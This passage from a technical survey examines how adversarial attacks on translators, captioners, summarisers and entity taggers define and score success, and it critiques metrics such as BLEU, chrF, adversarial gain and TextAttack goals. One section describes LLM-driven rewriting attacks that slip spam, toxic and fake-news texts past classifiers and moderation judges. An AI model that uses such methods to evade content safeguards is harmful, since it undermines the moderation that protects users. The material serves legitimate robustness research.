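If an edit makes the translator begin with "Demonstranten" (protesters) instead of "Polizist" (policeman), the logits at the second position now score words that could follow "Demonstranten". The word "hilft" (helps) may lose the top score there only because the word order changed. From the first changed word on, the loss compares the two translations position by position, even though their words no longer line up.

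The attacker also has to choose which prefix to use when computing the loss. If it is the original output, the logits at the fifth position show what the model would write after the first four original words, which it will never write if the attack is working. Using the model's current output instead gives the logits that actually decide the next word, but these can all jump when an early word changes. The gradient doesn't account for such jumps because it treats the prefix as fixed.

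A goal that specifies the whole output avoids the problem. Show-and-Fool uses the target caption itself as the prefix, a practice called teacher forcing. If the first target word has the highest score, the model writes it, so the prefix for the second word matches the one used in the loss. The same holds for each later word. When the goal specifies only keywords, the target sentence is unknown, so the attack starts with the original caption as the prefix and replaces it with the model's current caption every five steps.

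This reasoning holds only if each target word is the model's most probable next word, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee that. If nineteen words of a twenty-word target each have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 2, the average is only 0.11. But the model gives that one word a probability of about 14%, so it may well write a different word and continue from that instead. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the same mismatch in ordinary training. The model learns to predict each word from correct preceding words, but in use it has to predict from its own, and one mistake can lead to a series of others.

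*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in a model that describes images. An attack could bring the teacher-forced loss for the caption "A coconut." close to zero while the model, writing freely, still gave its original description. Only 9 of 200 images clearly showed the gap, with a low loss but no target word in the output. Another 38 had both a low loss and the target word, and the other 153 never reached a low loss. Attacks that try to make a language model produce a chosen text also commonly score the probability of that text, so the gap can arise there too.

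An attacker may want certain words at certain positions and not care about the rest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, treat the remaining words as unknowns. Their goal is the total probability of all captions that have the chosen words in the chosen places. This gives a position-by-position goal a clear meaning, because every fixed word is scored after prefixes that could really precede it. The exact sum is too large to compute, since 10,000 possible words and four free positions give 10^16 terms. Xu and colleagues keep only the three most likely words at each free position, which leaves 81 terms.

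### Targeted attacks on translation systems

Targeted goals matter in translation because some errors do much more harm than others. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) describe a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and police wrongly arrested a man. "Fish bicycle" would have been a much less harmful mistake, as they point out, but BLEU would score both translations at zero against "good morning".

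"On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation" introduced two goals for translation systems that read text character by character. One is to remove a word from the translation, such as "not" or "joked", by raising the model's loss on that word alone. The other is to replace a word by lowering the loss on its substitute. In one example, misspelling the German "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation.

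Their success test for removal also asks that the rest of the translation stay intact. It compares the attacked translation *T*′ with an ideal result *T*\*, which is the original translation *T* with only the target word blanked out. The attack succeeds if

BLEU(*T*, *T*′) / BLEU(*T*, *T*\*) ≥ α,

where a higher α allows less damage to the other words. An unchanged translation would also pass this formula, since its BLEU is 1, so the test makes sense only with a separate check that the word has gone.

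*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) describes another attack that aims to insert a keyword into the translation. Like Seq2Sick, it finds the position where the keyword's score trails the highest score by the least. It then lowers the cross-entropy there, which is minus the logarithm of the keyword's probability, and chooses the position again in every round. Fixing the position at the start sharply reduced the success rate, which fits with how logits change when the prefix changes.

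They tested both attacks on transformers. When the goal was to insert the word for "war", their attack succeeded on 99.29% of sentences in French and 83.84% in German, compared with 86.68% and 27.41% for Seq2Sick. Seq2Sick's near-perfect results with one keyword in 2018 are therefore weak evidence of how well it works on another model with another word.

In other tests, the keyword was the second most likely word at some position. Such a word is often a reasonable alternative to the first, so producing it may not be an error. In the paper's example, the keyword was "programme", and the attack changed the French translation of "rescue package" from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". This counts as a success, although both translations are acceptable.

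A keyword attack can also succeed because the edit adds the keyword's meaning to the input. In one of Seq2Sick's translation examples, the target was "Hund sitzt" (dog sits), and the edit put the word "dog" into the English sentence. A translator that then writes "Hund" is translating correctly. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in English-to-Chinese translation. They used a bilingual dictionary and counted a success as invalid if the edit had added an English equivalent of the inserted Chinese word or deleted an English equivalent of the removed one. The last column below is the success rate without the invalid cases.

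| Attack | Goal | Success | Share invalid | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | insert a word | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| TextFooler with gradients | remove a word | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Targeted Flips | remove a word | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |
| Random replacement of 30% of tokens | remove a word | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |

Random replacement did better than Targeted Flips, an attack designed for this goal, both before and after the correction.

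Wu and colleagues propose a different goal. The attacker picks a word in the source sentence and may edit anything except that word. The attack succeeds if none of the word's dictionary translations appears in the output and the edited sentence is still fluent. The goal checks for several translations because an edit can change the word's sense. For example, "working" may have one Chinese translation when it refers to a job and another when it refers to a machine.

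Their loss adds up a margin for each of these translations at every step of the output. Seq2Sick takes a minimum instead, because a keyword needs the highest score at only one position to appear, whereas keeping a word out means preventing it from scoring highest at any position. The goal also works better when the prefix changes, because it doesn't matter where in the new sentence the translation would have been.

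On a transformer, their attack succeeded on 72.91% of examples under these rules, compared with 47.19% for a version of Seq2Sick with its loss reversed. The success rate of random replacement fell to 10.60%, so protecting the source word removed most of the easy successes. Fluency was harder to achieve, as human raters judged only 34% of the attack's edited sentences fully meaningful, though they called just 6% meaningless. A missing dictionary translation can also be harmless if the system used a synonym that the dictionary lacks.

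The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* tries to make the model output a whole sentence, such as "Are you insane?", in several languages at once. Its loss sums the cross-entropy of every target word in every language. The paper describes this as teacher forcing, but its equation and algorithm condition each word on the model's own earlier predictions. If the output begins with "The", the loss measures how well the model predicts "you" after "The" instead of after "Are". This mismatch disappears as the attack gets the model to output the first target words correctly.

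That attack can also replace the target phrase with one that should be easier for the model to produce. It translates the phrase back and forth through many languages and uses the version that comes up most often. For example, "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", which has the same meaning. This replacement is allowed because the targeted goal is defined by meaning, whereas the new wording would not meet a keyword goal.

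Other recent objectives don't use the translator's word scores. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* tests its attack on the commercial services of Baidu, Alibaba and Google, using only the finished text they return. Zogaj and colleagues reward a fall in the estimated quality of the whole translation, regardless of which word is wrong or where. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) optimises the source text against Sentinel, the model that predicts difficulty without seeing a translation. It chooses new tokens using gradients from both Sentinel and a measure of grammaticality. This objective never uses a victim model's output, so it doesn't test whether any translator fails. Zogaj and colleagues' results with Sentinel show why such a test is needed.

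## Whether a changed output is a worse output

A small edit to a film review usually doesn't change its correct label, so a new label from the classifier is good evidence of an error. A correct translation, however, should change whenever the meaning of the source changes. If an edit turns "two tablets" into "three tablets", the number in the translation should change too, but a bad translator might still write "two". A goal function that measures only how far the output has moved would count the correct translation as progress for the attack, but not the wrong one.

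Constraints on the edit are meant to prevent such changes of meaning but often let some through. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", which alters one word and reverses the meaning. They argue that an attack should preserve meaning in the source and destroy it in the output, and that researchers should measure both.

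### The correct answer or the model's own

The reference for the output can be a human translation or the model's own translation of the unedited text (its clean output). TextAttack's documentation describes both, as do the library's two 2020 papers. In the documentation, the BLEU goal uses "the reference translation", while the general class for text goals lists "the original output of the model". Since the user supplies the reference, results reported for "the BLEU goal" can measure difference from human translations or from clean outputs.

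The difference matters most when the clean output was already poor. Suppose the human translation is "take two tablets after meals" and the model's clean output is "take two tables after meals". The table shows how many words differ from the human translation and from the clean output in three outputs the model might return after an edit.

| Output after the edit | Differences from the human translation | Differences from the clean output |
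|---|---|---|
| take two tables after meals | 1 | 0 |
| take two tablets after meals | 0 | 1 |
| take ten tables after meals | 2 | 1 |

When the clean output is the reference, an edit that repairs the translation gets the same score as one that introduces a dangerous dose. Using the human reference separates the two, but in the first row it also counts the model's original error as part of the attack's effect. Subtracting the clean output's error would fix that.

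### Weighing the source against the output

Michel and colleagues do this subtraction. Let *y* be the human translation, *T* the clean output, *T*′ the attacked output and *s* a similarity between 0 and 1. The relative fall in quality is

*d* = (*s*(*y*, *T*) − *s*(*y*, *T*′)) / *s*(*y*, *T*),

or 0 if the attacked output is at least as close to the human translation as the clean one was. They then add the similarity between the original source *x* and the edited source *x*′:

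*S* = *s*(*x*, *x*′) + *d*.

The attack succeeds if *S* is above 1, the score of an unedited text. This means *d* > 1 − *s*(*x*, *x*′), so the translation must lose a larger share of its quality than the edited source loses in similarity to the original. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately and using the sum only when a single number is needed.

The choice of criterion can reverse the ranking of attacks. The table shows results for a French-to-English LSTM that processed whole words. The attacker replaced three words per sentence under one of three rules, and the similarity measure was chrF.

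| Replacement allowed | Source similarity | Relative fall | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the 10 nearest words in the model's embedding | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Unrestricted replacement damaged the translations most, but it damaged the sources slightly more than the translations. Swapping letters was the only rule that passed consistently across the models and languages tested. That result depends partly on chrF, which still counts the matching letters in a misspelt word. Under METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems, substituting nearby words preserved the source better than swapping letters in Czech and German, but not in French.

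In one of their examples, the attacker misspelt three words of "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", which the human translator had translated as "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits". The model's clean output was a clumsy but complete sentence, and its attacked output was just "de plus". Source similarity was 0.81 and the relative fall was 0.84, so *S* is 1.65 and the attack easily meets the criterion.

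In the other example, the attacker misspelt two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969". The clean output was "This was in July 1969" and the attacked output was "This is. in 1969". Source similarity was 0.54 and the relative fall was 0, so *S* is 0.54 and the attack fails. The similarity score is hard to defend because a French reader would understand the misspelt sentence at once, and so is the fall of 0, because the translation has lost the month. The fall is probably 0 because the human translation began "This is", which matches the attacked output but not the clean one.

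This attack might well have counted as a success under human ratings. Michel and colleagues rate similarity in meaning on a six-point scale, on which 4 stands for equal meaning with some unnatural expressions and 2 for a difference in some key information. If a rater gave the source pair 4, the clean output 5 and the attacked output 2, dividing the ratings by 5 would give a source similarity of 0.8, a relative fall in output similarity of 0.6 and an *S* of 1.4.

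They used human raters only to choose a metric. Raters scored 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, and 1,200 English pairs of a human translation and a model's output. Two people rated every pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table gives each metric's correlation with the ratings.

| Language | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (sources) | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
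| English (translations) | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best, although its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even so, a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. For French sentences with swapped letters, the kind of edit in both examples above, it dropped to 0.383. Nobody asked the raters whether attacks with *S* above 1 had really exposed an error, so the study supports chrF over BLEU but doesn't validate the threshold.

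The formula has two other weaknesses. First, it uses the relative fall in translation quality, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as 0.5, whereas an equal drop from 0.80 to 0.75 counts as 0.06. Small changes to a translation that was already bad can therefore look like severe damage. Second, because the formula adds this fall to the source similarity, a large fall can make up for low similarity. An edit that halves the source similarity passes if the translation loses 51% of its quality. A separate minimum for source similarity would prevent this.

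### Attacking without a human translation

Real attackers seldom have a human translation of each text. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*. For each of 1,418 passages of English news, they generated up to 1,000 paraphrases and chose the one that best combined a small change to the source with a large change to the translation. They measured the change in translation against the human reference in one condition and against the clean output in the other. In both conditions, they judged the result by Michel and colleagues' criterion, using the human reference. The table shows the share of passages with each outcome when the attacker could query the victim model.

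| Reference used to choose the edit | *S* above 1 | No viable edit found | *S* below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Clean output | 66% | 1% | 33% |

The attacker with access to human translations and the one without succeeded about equally often. The first could detect when no paraphrase was worth using and leave the text unchanged. The second used one anyway, and in a third of cases it harmed the source more than the translation. High similarity to the source and a large change in the output therefore did not reliably show that the translation had become worse.

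The gap was wider when Merkhofer and colleagues tried edits chosen for one system on another. Of 56 pairings, 16 had an average *S* above 1 when human references guided the attack, and only 2 when clean outputs did. They suggest that the attack without a human reference may have been changing parts of the translation that were already wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the human reference, because they used the same text to choose those edits and to score them.

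They also found that adding similarities from two languages can mislead because chrF scores have different scales in different languages. For example, translations of the same headline and opening sentence about an Afghan election had a chrF similarity of 0.61 in English, 0.65 in German, 0.58 in Czech and 0.13 in Chinese. The researchers therefore measured how chrF scores are distributed over random strings in each language and converted every score to its English equivalent. This correction reduced the number of successes among the 56 pairings with human references from 31 to 16, so about half of the original successes came from mismatched scales.

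### Adversarial gain

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, divide where Michel and colleagues add. Their measure, which they adapt from control theory, is

gain = distance between clean and attacked outputs / distance between original and edited inputs.

Under this measure, a large change in the output is acceptable if the input also changed a lot. The user can choose any distances to measure the two changes. For summaries, Henderson and colleagues used InferSent, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and defined the distance as one minus the cosine similarity of the vectors. The measure always compares the changed output with the clean output, so it needs no human-written answer.

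If the input distance is 1 − *s*(*x*, *x*′) and the output distance is the relative fall *d*, the two approaches share a threshold, because the gain is above 1 exactly when *S* is above 1. With these numbers, the lawsuit sentence has a gain of 0.84 / 0.19 = 4.4 and the July sentence has a gain of 0.

The July result changes when the attacked output is compared with the clean output, as Henderson and colleagues intend. If distance is simply the share of words changed, the input distance is 0.5, because the attacker changed two of the four words. The output distance is 0.4, because two of the five words in the clean output changed or disappeared. The gain is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so it now reflects the missing month. For the lawsuit sentence, three of nine input words changed and no words from the clean output remained, for a gain of 3. A distance based on meaning might be close to zero for the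 misspellings. With an input distance of 0.05, the July sentence would have a gain of 8.

Gain therefore needs a threshold suited to the distances it uses. Henderson and colleagues estimate one by computing gain for randomly chosen pairs of ordinary texts. In summarisation, the average was 2.17 for these pairs and 134.62 for texts edited by Seq2Sick. They say a gain above the ordinary average makes an error more likely but doesn't prove one. Many ordinary pairs must also exceed that average, and a pair of unrelated news stories is an odd basis for judging a one-word edit.

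Their own examples show how the measure can mislead. The input "leading season scorers in the bundesliga after saturday's third-round games" produced the summary "games standings". When the attack changed "games" to "periods", the summary became "Scorers after third-round period". The gain was 9.5, far above the threshold, but the new summary is arguably better because the text is about scorers. The clean output was a poor reference, as in the "tables" example.

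In another case, the attack replaced seven words of a sentence about South Korean handball with "beef". The InferSent distance between the two inputs was only 0.15, and the gain of 3.59 still counted as suspicious, although no summariser could be expected to make sense of the altered text.

Dividing also inflates the result when the input distance is close to zero. Changing "hamas-led" to "gaza-israel" in one text gave an input distance of 0.00 to two decimals and a gain of 4,693.82, even after the researchers added 0.0001 to the denominator. One such text in a hundred adds 47 to the average, so the average of 134.62 is a poor guide to a typical attack. A search that used gain as its score would also favour trivial edits. An edit with an input distance of 0.01 and a fall of 0.05 has a gain of 5 and would rank above the lawsuit attack, although its *S* is lower, at 1.04 against 1.65.

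Gain and *S* both account for the change to the source, but a plain keyword goal does not. Henderson and colleagues criticised Seq2Sick's "Hund sitzt" example on this ground in 2018.

### Changing the class of a translation

A classifier can give a rough indication of whether a translation's meaning has changed. In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) run a sentiment or topic classifier on the output of a translator. Their attack, ACT, succeeds only if it meets two conditions:

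- The BLEU score between the clean and attacked translations is below 0.4.
- The logit of some wrong class exceeds the logit of the correct class by more than 2. With two classes, this means a probability of at least 0.88 for the wrong one.

To decide which words to edit first, ACT deletes each in turn and measures the fall in the correct class's logit plus three times the BLEU score. Its other components come from existing attacks in TextAttack, so the goal function is the main new part.

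In one successful attack, the edit changed "a solidly entertaining little film" to "a solidly goofy little film". The French translation went from "très divertissant" (very entertaining) to "complètement dégueulasse" (completely disgusting), which is far harsher than "goofy". The BLEU condition is meant to exclude cases like another of the paper's examples, in which the classifier mistakenly labeled a correct French translation of "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting" as a positive review.

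The table gives results for Marian, an English-to-French translator. Success was measured with a second classifier that the attack never used. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news items on four topics. The nearest-word attack comes from Michel and colleagues, and TransFool is another attack on translators designed only to lower quality.

| Attack | Class changed, SST-2 | BLEU with clean output, SST-2 | Class changed, AG News |
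|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest words | 9.0% | 51.0 | 2.0% |
| Seq2Sick | 2.1% | 41.8 | not reported |
| TransFool | 10.2% | 44.9 | 3.3% |
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.2% | 29.7 | 22.8% |
| ACT with BAE | 38.1% | 45.7 | 7.6% |

The older attacks were not designed to change the class, so ACT's lead is unsurprising. Seq2Sick, one of the older attacks, moved the translations a long way from the clean ones but changed their sentiment only about one time in fifty, which suggests that many of the changes that satisfy a similarity goal are just rewording.

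Making the goal stricter raised the success rate. When the attack stopped as soon as its own classifier changed its label, the second classifier agreed only 28.1% of the time. Requiring the logit margin raised this to 37.7%, requiring a low BLEU score to 36.2%, and requiring both to the 40.2% in the table. An edit that barely crosses one classifier's boundary may exploit a quirk of that classifier, while a larger change is more likely to work on another. The stricter goals also required heavier edits, and average similarity to the source fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

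The classifier's errors still affect the goal function. On ordinary translated reviews, the attack's classifier was right 88.9% of the time and the second one 90.9%, but the search favors texts that its classifier gets wrong. The attack's success rate fell to 31.8% with a less accurate classifier (83.7%) and rose to 46.0% when two classifiers guided the attack.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues had three French speakers label the sentiment of each of 80 successful attacked translations. The paper reports 71.3% agreement between the majority label and "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)". They evidently mean agreement with the classifier's new label, since they conclude that most translations had the sentiment the classifier predicted. The dataset's label is the original sentiment, so the literal reading would mean that most of the translations kept that sentiment, which would count heavily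 against the attack. About 29% of all attacks really changed the sentiment of the translation on their reading, compared with about 12% on the literal reading.

Even a real change of sentiment in the translation may not be an error, because the edit may have changed the sentiment of the source. An English classifier gave the same label before and after the edit for only 72% of the attacked sentences. When the researchers required that label to stay the same, the success rate fell from 40.2% to 33.9%. The lower figure is fairer, although it depends on classifiers in both languages. ACT also finds only errors that move the output from one of the chosen classes to another, so with a sentiment classifier it will miss a changed dose or date.

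### Relative falls on commercial translators

The table shows the relative drops in BLEU when the clustering attack was tested on commercial translators, with the average similarity between original and edited source texts in brackets. PROTES, an earlier attack that needs only the translated text, averaged between 35 and 57 queries per text.

| Translator and language | One candidate | Best of five candidates | PROTES |
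|---|---|---|---|
| Google, French | 0.23 (0.878) | 0.27 (0.871) | 0.20 (0.694) |
| Alibaba, French | 0.41 (0.881) | 0.49 (0.878) | 0.38 (0.677) |
| Baidu, French | 0.40 (0.879) | 0.46 (0.876) | 0.36 (0.678) |
| Google, Chinese | 0.41 (0.868) | 0.47 (0.863) | 0.38 (0.711) |
| Alibaba, Chinese | 0.57 (0.866) | 0.64 (0.863) | 0.64 (0.669) |
| Baidu, Chinese | 0.57 (0.873) | 0.60 (0.870) | 0.68 (0.669) |

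In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, the proposed attack's largest lead over the best earlier attack is 0.11 BLEU, on Alibaba's French translations. On Baidu's Chinese translations, PROTES was ahead by 0.08. The abstract gives the lead over earlier results as up to 0.64, but that figure is how far the attack lowered BLEU on Alibaba's Chinese translations, where PROTES did equally well.

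Adding source similarity to the fall in BLEU, as Michel and colleagues do, reverses the order of the two attacks on Baidu's Chinese translations, with 1.47 for the new attack and 1.35 for PROTES. PROTES made much heavier edits, so more of its fall may come from translations that correctly followed a changed source. The sums shouldn't be compared with the threshold of 1, however, because source similarity is computed from sentence vectors and the fall from BLEU, and nobody has calibrated the two. Every attack also caused larger falls in Chinese than in French on all three services. This may reflect the metrics as much as the translators, since chrF behaves so differently in Chinese.

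### Language models as judges

A language model could in principle avoid many of these problems by judging whether the attacked translation is a correct translation of the edited source. Like quality estimation, this would need no reference output. The available evidence mostly concerns the narrower task of judging whether an edited *input* has kept its meaning.

*From Insight to Exploit* uses a language model to judge similarity in attacks on classifiers that detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In its simpler attack, Static Deceptor, one model rewrites the text for up to eight rounds. In Dynamic Deceptor, other models first explain the classifier's answer and write instructions for the rewrite. Either attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the rewritten text and the judge's similarity score reaches a threshold.

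The main evidence in the judge's favour is that its scores clearly separated similar pairs of texts from dissimilar ones. Llama 3 70B gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, and the researchers set the threshold at 6. GPT-4o's scores were steadier, and they set its threshold at 7. A clear gap makes the threshold easy to choose, but it doesn't show that the judge classifies pairs correctly.

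When Llama served as victim, attacker and judge, Static Deceptor beat Dynamic Deceptor on both spam datasets, by 74.0% to 63.5% and by 75.4% to 61.3%. The researchers then read the results and found that many of Static Deceptor's texts were short fragments of the original message, which Llama had still scored as highly similar to it. When GPT-4o filled all three roles, Dynamic Deceptor won on both datasets, by 51.5% to 25.3% and by 47.4% to 44.1%. The researchers recommend GPT-4o as the judge.

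In the fake-news task, the attacking model sometimes inserted an invented scenario and still got a high similarity score. Every attack on Llama in that task succeeded when Llama was also the judge, compared with 60.9% when GPT-4o was both attacker and judge. GPT-4o's stricter judgements may explain part of the difference, though the attacker changed as well. The rewritten toxic comments were often milder than the originals, and spam messages often lost their links and phone numbers, so a victim model that classifies such a text as harmless may be right.

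Two attacks described earlier give similar reasons for caution. Human raters contradicted the language model that judged how natural Zogaj and colleagues' rewrites were. RL-ATTACK looked far stronger against GPT-3.5-Turbo when Llama Guard was the judge than when OpenAI's moderation service was.

Llama 3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and newer models may well judge better. Even with a better judge, though, the search would keep whatever the judge wrongly approves. ACT's use of a second classifier suggests a remedy in which one judge guides the attack and another, preferably from a different developer, decides whether it succeeded. People would then need to check only a sample, including some of the rejected attacks, since a judge that overlooks real errors makes the victim model look safer than it is. Cost limits how often an attack can consult a judge during the search. With GPT-4o, Dynamic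 Deceptor cost about 7 cents per text and Static Deceptor 1.5 cents, for at most eight rounds, whereas a greedy search can easily test hundreds of candidates.

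## Goals for models that label each word

A tagger gives each word of its input a label from a fixed list. In named entity recognition, the labels mark the names of people, organisations, places and so on. Many names have more than one word, so the labels must also show where a name begins and where it continues. The usual scheme, BIO, puts B on the first word of an entity, I on each later word inside it and O on every word outside an entity. A tagger that gets "Maria Lopez joined Siemens" right returns

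B-PER, I-PER, O, B-ORG,

where PER stands for person and ORG for organisation. A program then reads off two entities, the person "Maria Lopez" and the organisation "Siemens". Without separate B and I tags, it couldn't tell one two-word name from two one-word names side by side.

Researchers usually score whole entities rather than individual tags. An entity counts as found only if the tagger gets both its type and its exact span right. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) applies this rule to a tagger that marks products and advertisers in generated answers. If the tagger labels one token too few or too many, it has missed the entity. Entity-level F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported entities that are right, and recall, the share of real entities that the tagger found.

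### One set of probabilities per word

With four entity types, BIO has nine tags, so the tagger returns four sets of nine probabilities for a four-word sentence. The classifier's score, 1 − *p*(correct), has a value for each word but none for the sentence. TextAttack's classification code requires a table with one row per text and raises an error if the scores have a third dimension. Returning a single sentence's rows as a table would pass the check only if the sentence had one word. With four words, the number of rows differs from the number of texts, which raises the same error.

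A wrapper could instead treat the whole tag sequence as one class. If the tagger chooses each tag independently, the probability of the correct sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tags. The wrapper could return this product as the probability of "right" and one minus the product as the probability of "wrong". The classification goal would run, but its success test would give wrong results on long texts. If a tagger gives the correct tag a probability of 0.95 on each of twenty words, the product is 0.36. TextAttack would skip the text as already wrong, although every tag is right.

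### Four goals for one sentence

A goal for taggers therefore has to combine the results for individual words. The table compares four ways to do this, assuming the tagger assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every entity tag it returns.

| Tags after the edit | Any tag wrong | Share of tags wrong | Summed confidence in "person" | 1 − F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | no | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| "Lopez" lost | yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
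| "Maria Lopez" lost | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "Maria Lopez" tagged as an organisation | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "joined" tagged as another organisation | yes | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.20 |

The share of wrong tags and F1 rank the first two attacks in opposite order. When the tagger loses only "Lopez", three of its four tags are still right, so accuracy is 0.75. But it now reports a person called "Maria", which is a false alarm as well as a miss. One of its two reported entities is right and it has found one of the two real ones, so F1 is 0.50. When it loses the whole name, accuracy falls to 0.50, but the one entity it still reports is right, so precision is 1, recall is still 0.5 and F1 rises to 0.67. A greedy search that scored attacks by 1 − F1 and had already removed "Lopez" would not remove "Maria" as well, because that would lower the score.

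The reversal depends on "Siemens". If "Maria Lopez" were the only entity in the sentence, both attacks would bring F1 to 0.

Which order is better depends on what the tagger is for. If a program uses it to black out names, missing the whole name is worse, because the reader then sees both words. If the tagger is used to fill a database of who works where, a false entry for "Maria" might do more harm than a missing one. The phishing detector in *PiMRef* (2025) relies on a tagger to find whom an email claims to come from and what it asks the reader to do, so the paper tests how often the tagger still finds both after an edit.

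"Any tag wrong" works as a success test but not as a score, and it gets easier to pass as texts get longer. If an edit had an independent 2% chance of changing each tag, it would succeed on 8% of four-word sentences and 55% of forty-word ones. This makes success rates hard to compare across datasets with different sentence lengths.

### Tag sequences that break the rules

Suppose an attack changes the tag for "Maria" to O but leaves "Lopez" as I-PER, so the tagger outputs O, I-PER, O, B-ORG. BIO doesn't allow this, because the I tag has no B before it. A lenient scorer treats "Lopez" as the start of an entity, which gives one false alarm and an F1 of 0.50. A strict scorer ignores the stray tag, which gives no false alarm and an F1 of 0.67. The same output therefore counts as a stronger attack under the lenient scorer.

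Lignos and Kamyab (2020, *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*) came across this when they couldn't reproduce the F1 scores of NCRF++, a popular toolkit whose scorer was stricter than the standard one. On the test set of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of tagged news, the stricter scorer raised F1 by an average of 0.52 points out of 100 with BIO and 0.58 with BIOES, a scheme that also marks the last word of an entity and has a separate tag for one-word entities.

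These taggers chose each word's tag independently. When Lignos and Kamyab added a layer that takes neighbouring tags into account, the average difference fell below 0.02 points. Half a point is small compared with the damage most attacks do. But early in training the gap could reach several points, presumably because a half-trained tagger outputs more invalid tag sequences. Adversarial examples might make a trained tagger do the same, in which case the choice of scorer would matter more under attack than on clean text.

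### TextAttack's entity goal

TextAttack's goal for taggers is the summed confidence in one entity type. The wrapper returns a list of items, each with a tag and a confidence, and the user chooses a suffix such as "PER". The score in TextAttack's code is

score = Σ *c*ᵢ, over all items *i* whose tag ends in the suffix,

where *c*ᵢ is the model's confidence in the tag of item *i*. The suffix "PER" covers both B-PER and I-PER. It doesn't match a model that spells the type "PERSON", for which the sum would be 0 before any edit. The stated aim is to reduce the sum, but the code returns it with a positive sign, so it suits only a search that lowers the score.

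The sum depends on how many items the model returns. Models such as BERT split uncommon words into pieces and can return a tag for each piece. If "Maria Lopez" consists of two pieces, each tagged as a person with a confidence of 0.95, the sum is 1.90. If a typo then splits "Lopez" into two pieces, and the model tags all three pieces as a person with a confidence of 0.80, the sum rises to 2.40 even though the model is less confident about every piece. A search for low sums would reject this edit but accept the reverse edit, which merges pieces and makes the model more confident.

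Dividing by the number of tagged pieces causes a different problem, because the average can rise when an edit succeeds. If two pieces of a name have confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, the average is about 0.78. If an edit makes the model stop tagging the second piece, the average rises to 0.95, so the attack looks worse even though the model now misses half the name. A safer score would sum one value for each original word, such as the confidence of its first piece, and count that value as 0 if the model no longer tags the piece as a person.

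The goal also doesn't measure changes to other types. Retagging "Maria Lopez" as an organisation brings the sum to 0, but a program that blacks out both people and organisations would still hide the name. Wrongly labelling other words as people raises the sum, so a search for missed names avoids these errors, even though they are common. OpenAI (2026) tested Privacy Filter, its model for finding personal information, on awkward formats. Spelling text out in the phonetic alphabet produced false alarms on words like "charlie" and "oscar", and web addresses broken across several lines could lead the model to label fragments as people.

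### SeqAttack

Because TextAttack didn't support taggers at the time, Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, extended it with a goal that covers all entity types at once. They average a score *g* over the *E* tokens that belong to real entities:

score = (1/*E*) Σ *g*ᵢ.

The value of *g* is 0 for a token whose correct tag is O, 1 − *p*(correct tag) for an entity token that the model still tags correctly, and 1 for an entity token with a wrong tag. On "Maria Lopez joined Siemens", with a confidence of 0.9 in each correct tag, the score starts at 0.10. It rises to 0.40 if the model mistags "Lopez" and 0.70 if it mistags the whole name, so it ranks these outcomes in the same order as the share of wrong tags does. Dividing by *E* keeps a sentence from scoring higher just because it has more entity tokens.

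The attack succeeds when at least one entity is mislabeled, but the average score can rank a failed edit above a successful one. If all three entity tokens keep their correct tags, each with a probability of 0.5, the attack has failed with a score of 0.50. If one token has a wrong tag and the other two keep their correct tags, each with a probability of 0.95, the attack has succeeded with a score of only 0.37.

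A strict version of the goal does not count a swap between B and I within the same type as an error. In one of the paper's examples, changing two numbers in a line of football results changed the tag of the club "Caen" from B-ORG to I-ORG, which is an error only under the ordinary goal. The strict goal suits a lenient scorer, which would still report "Caen" as an organisation unless another organisation came right before it.

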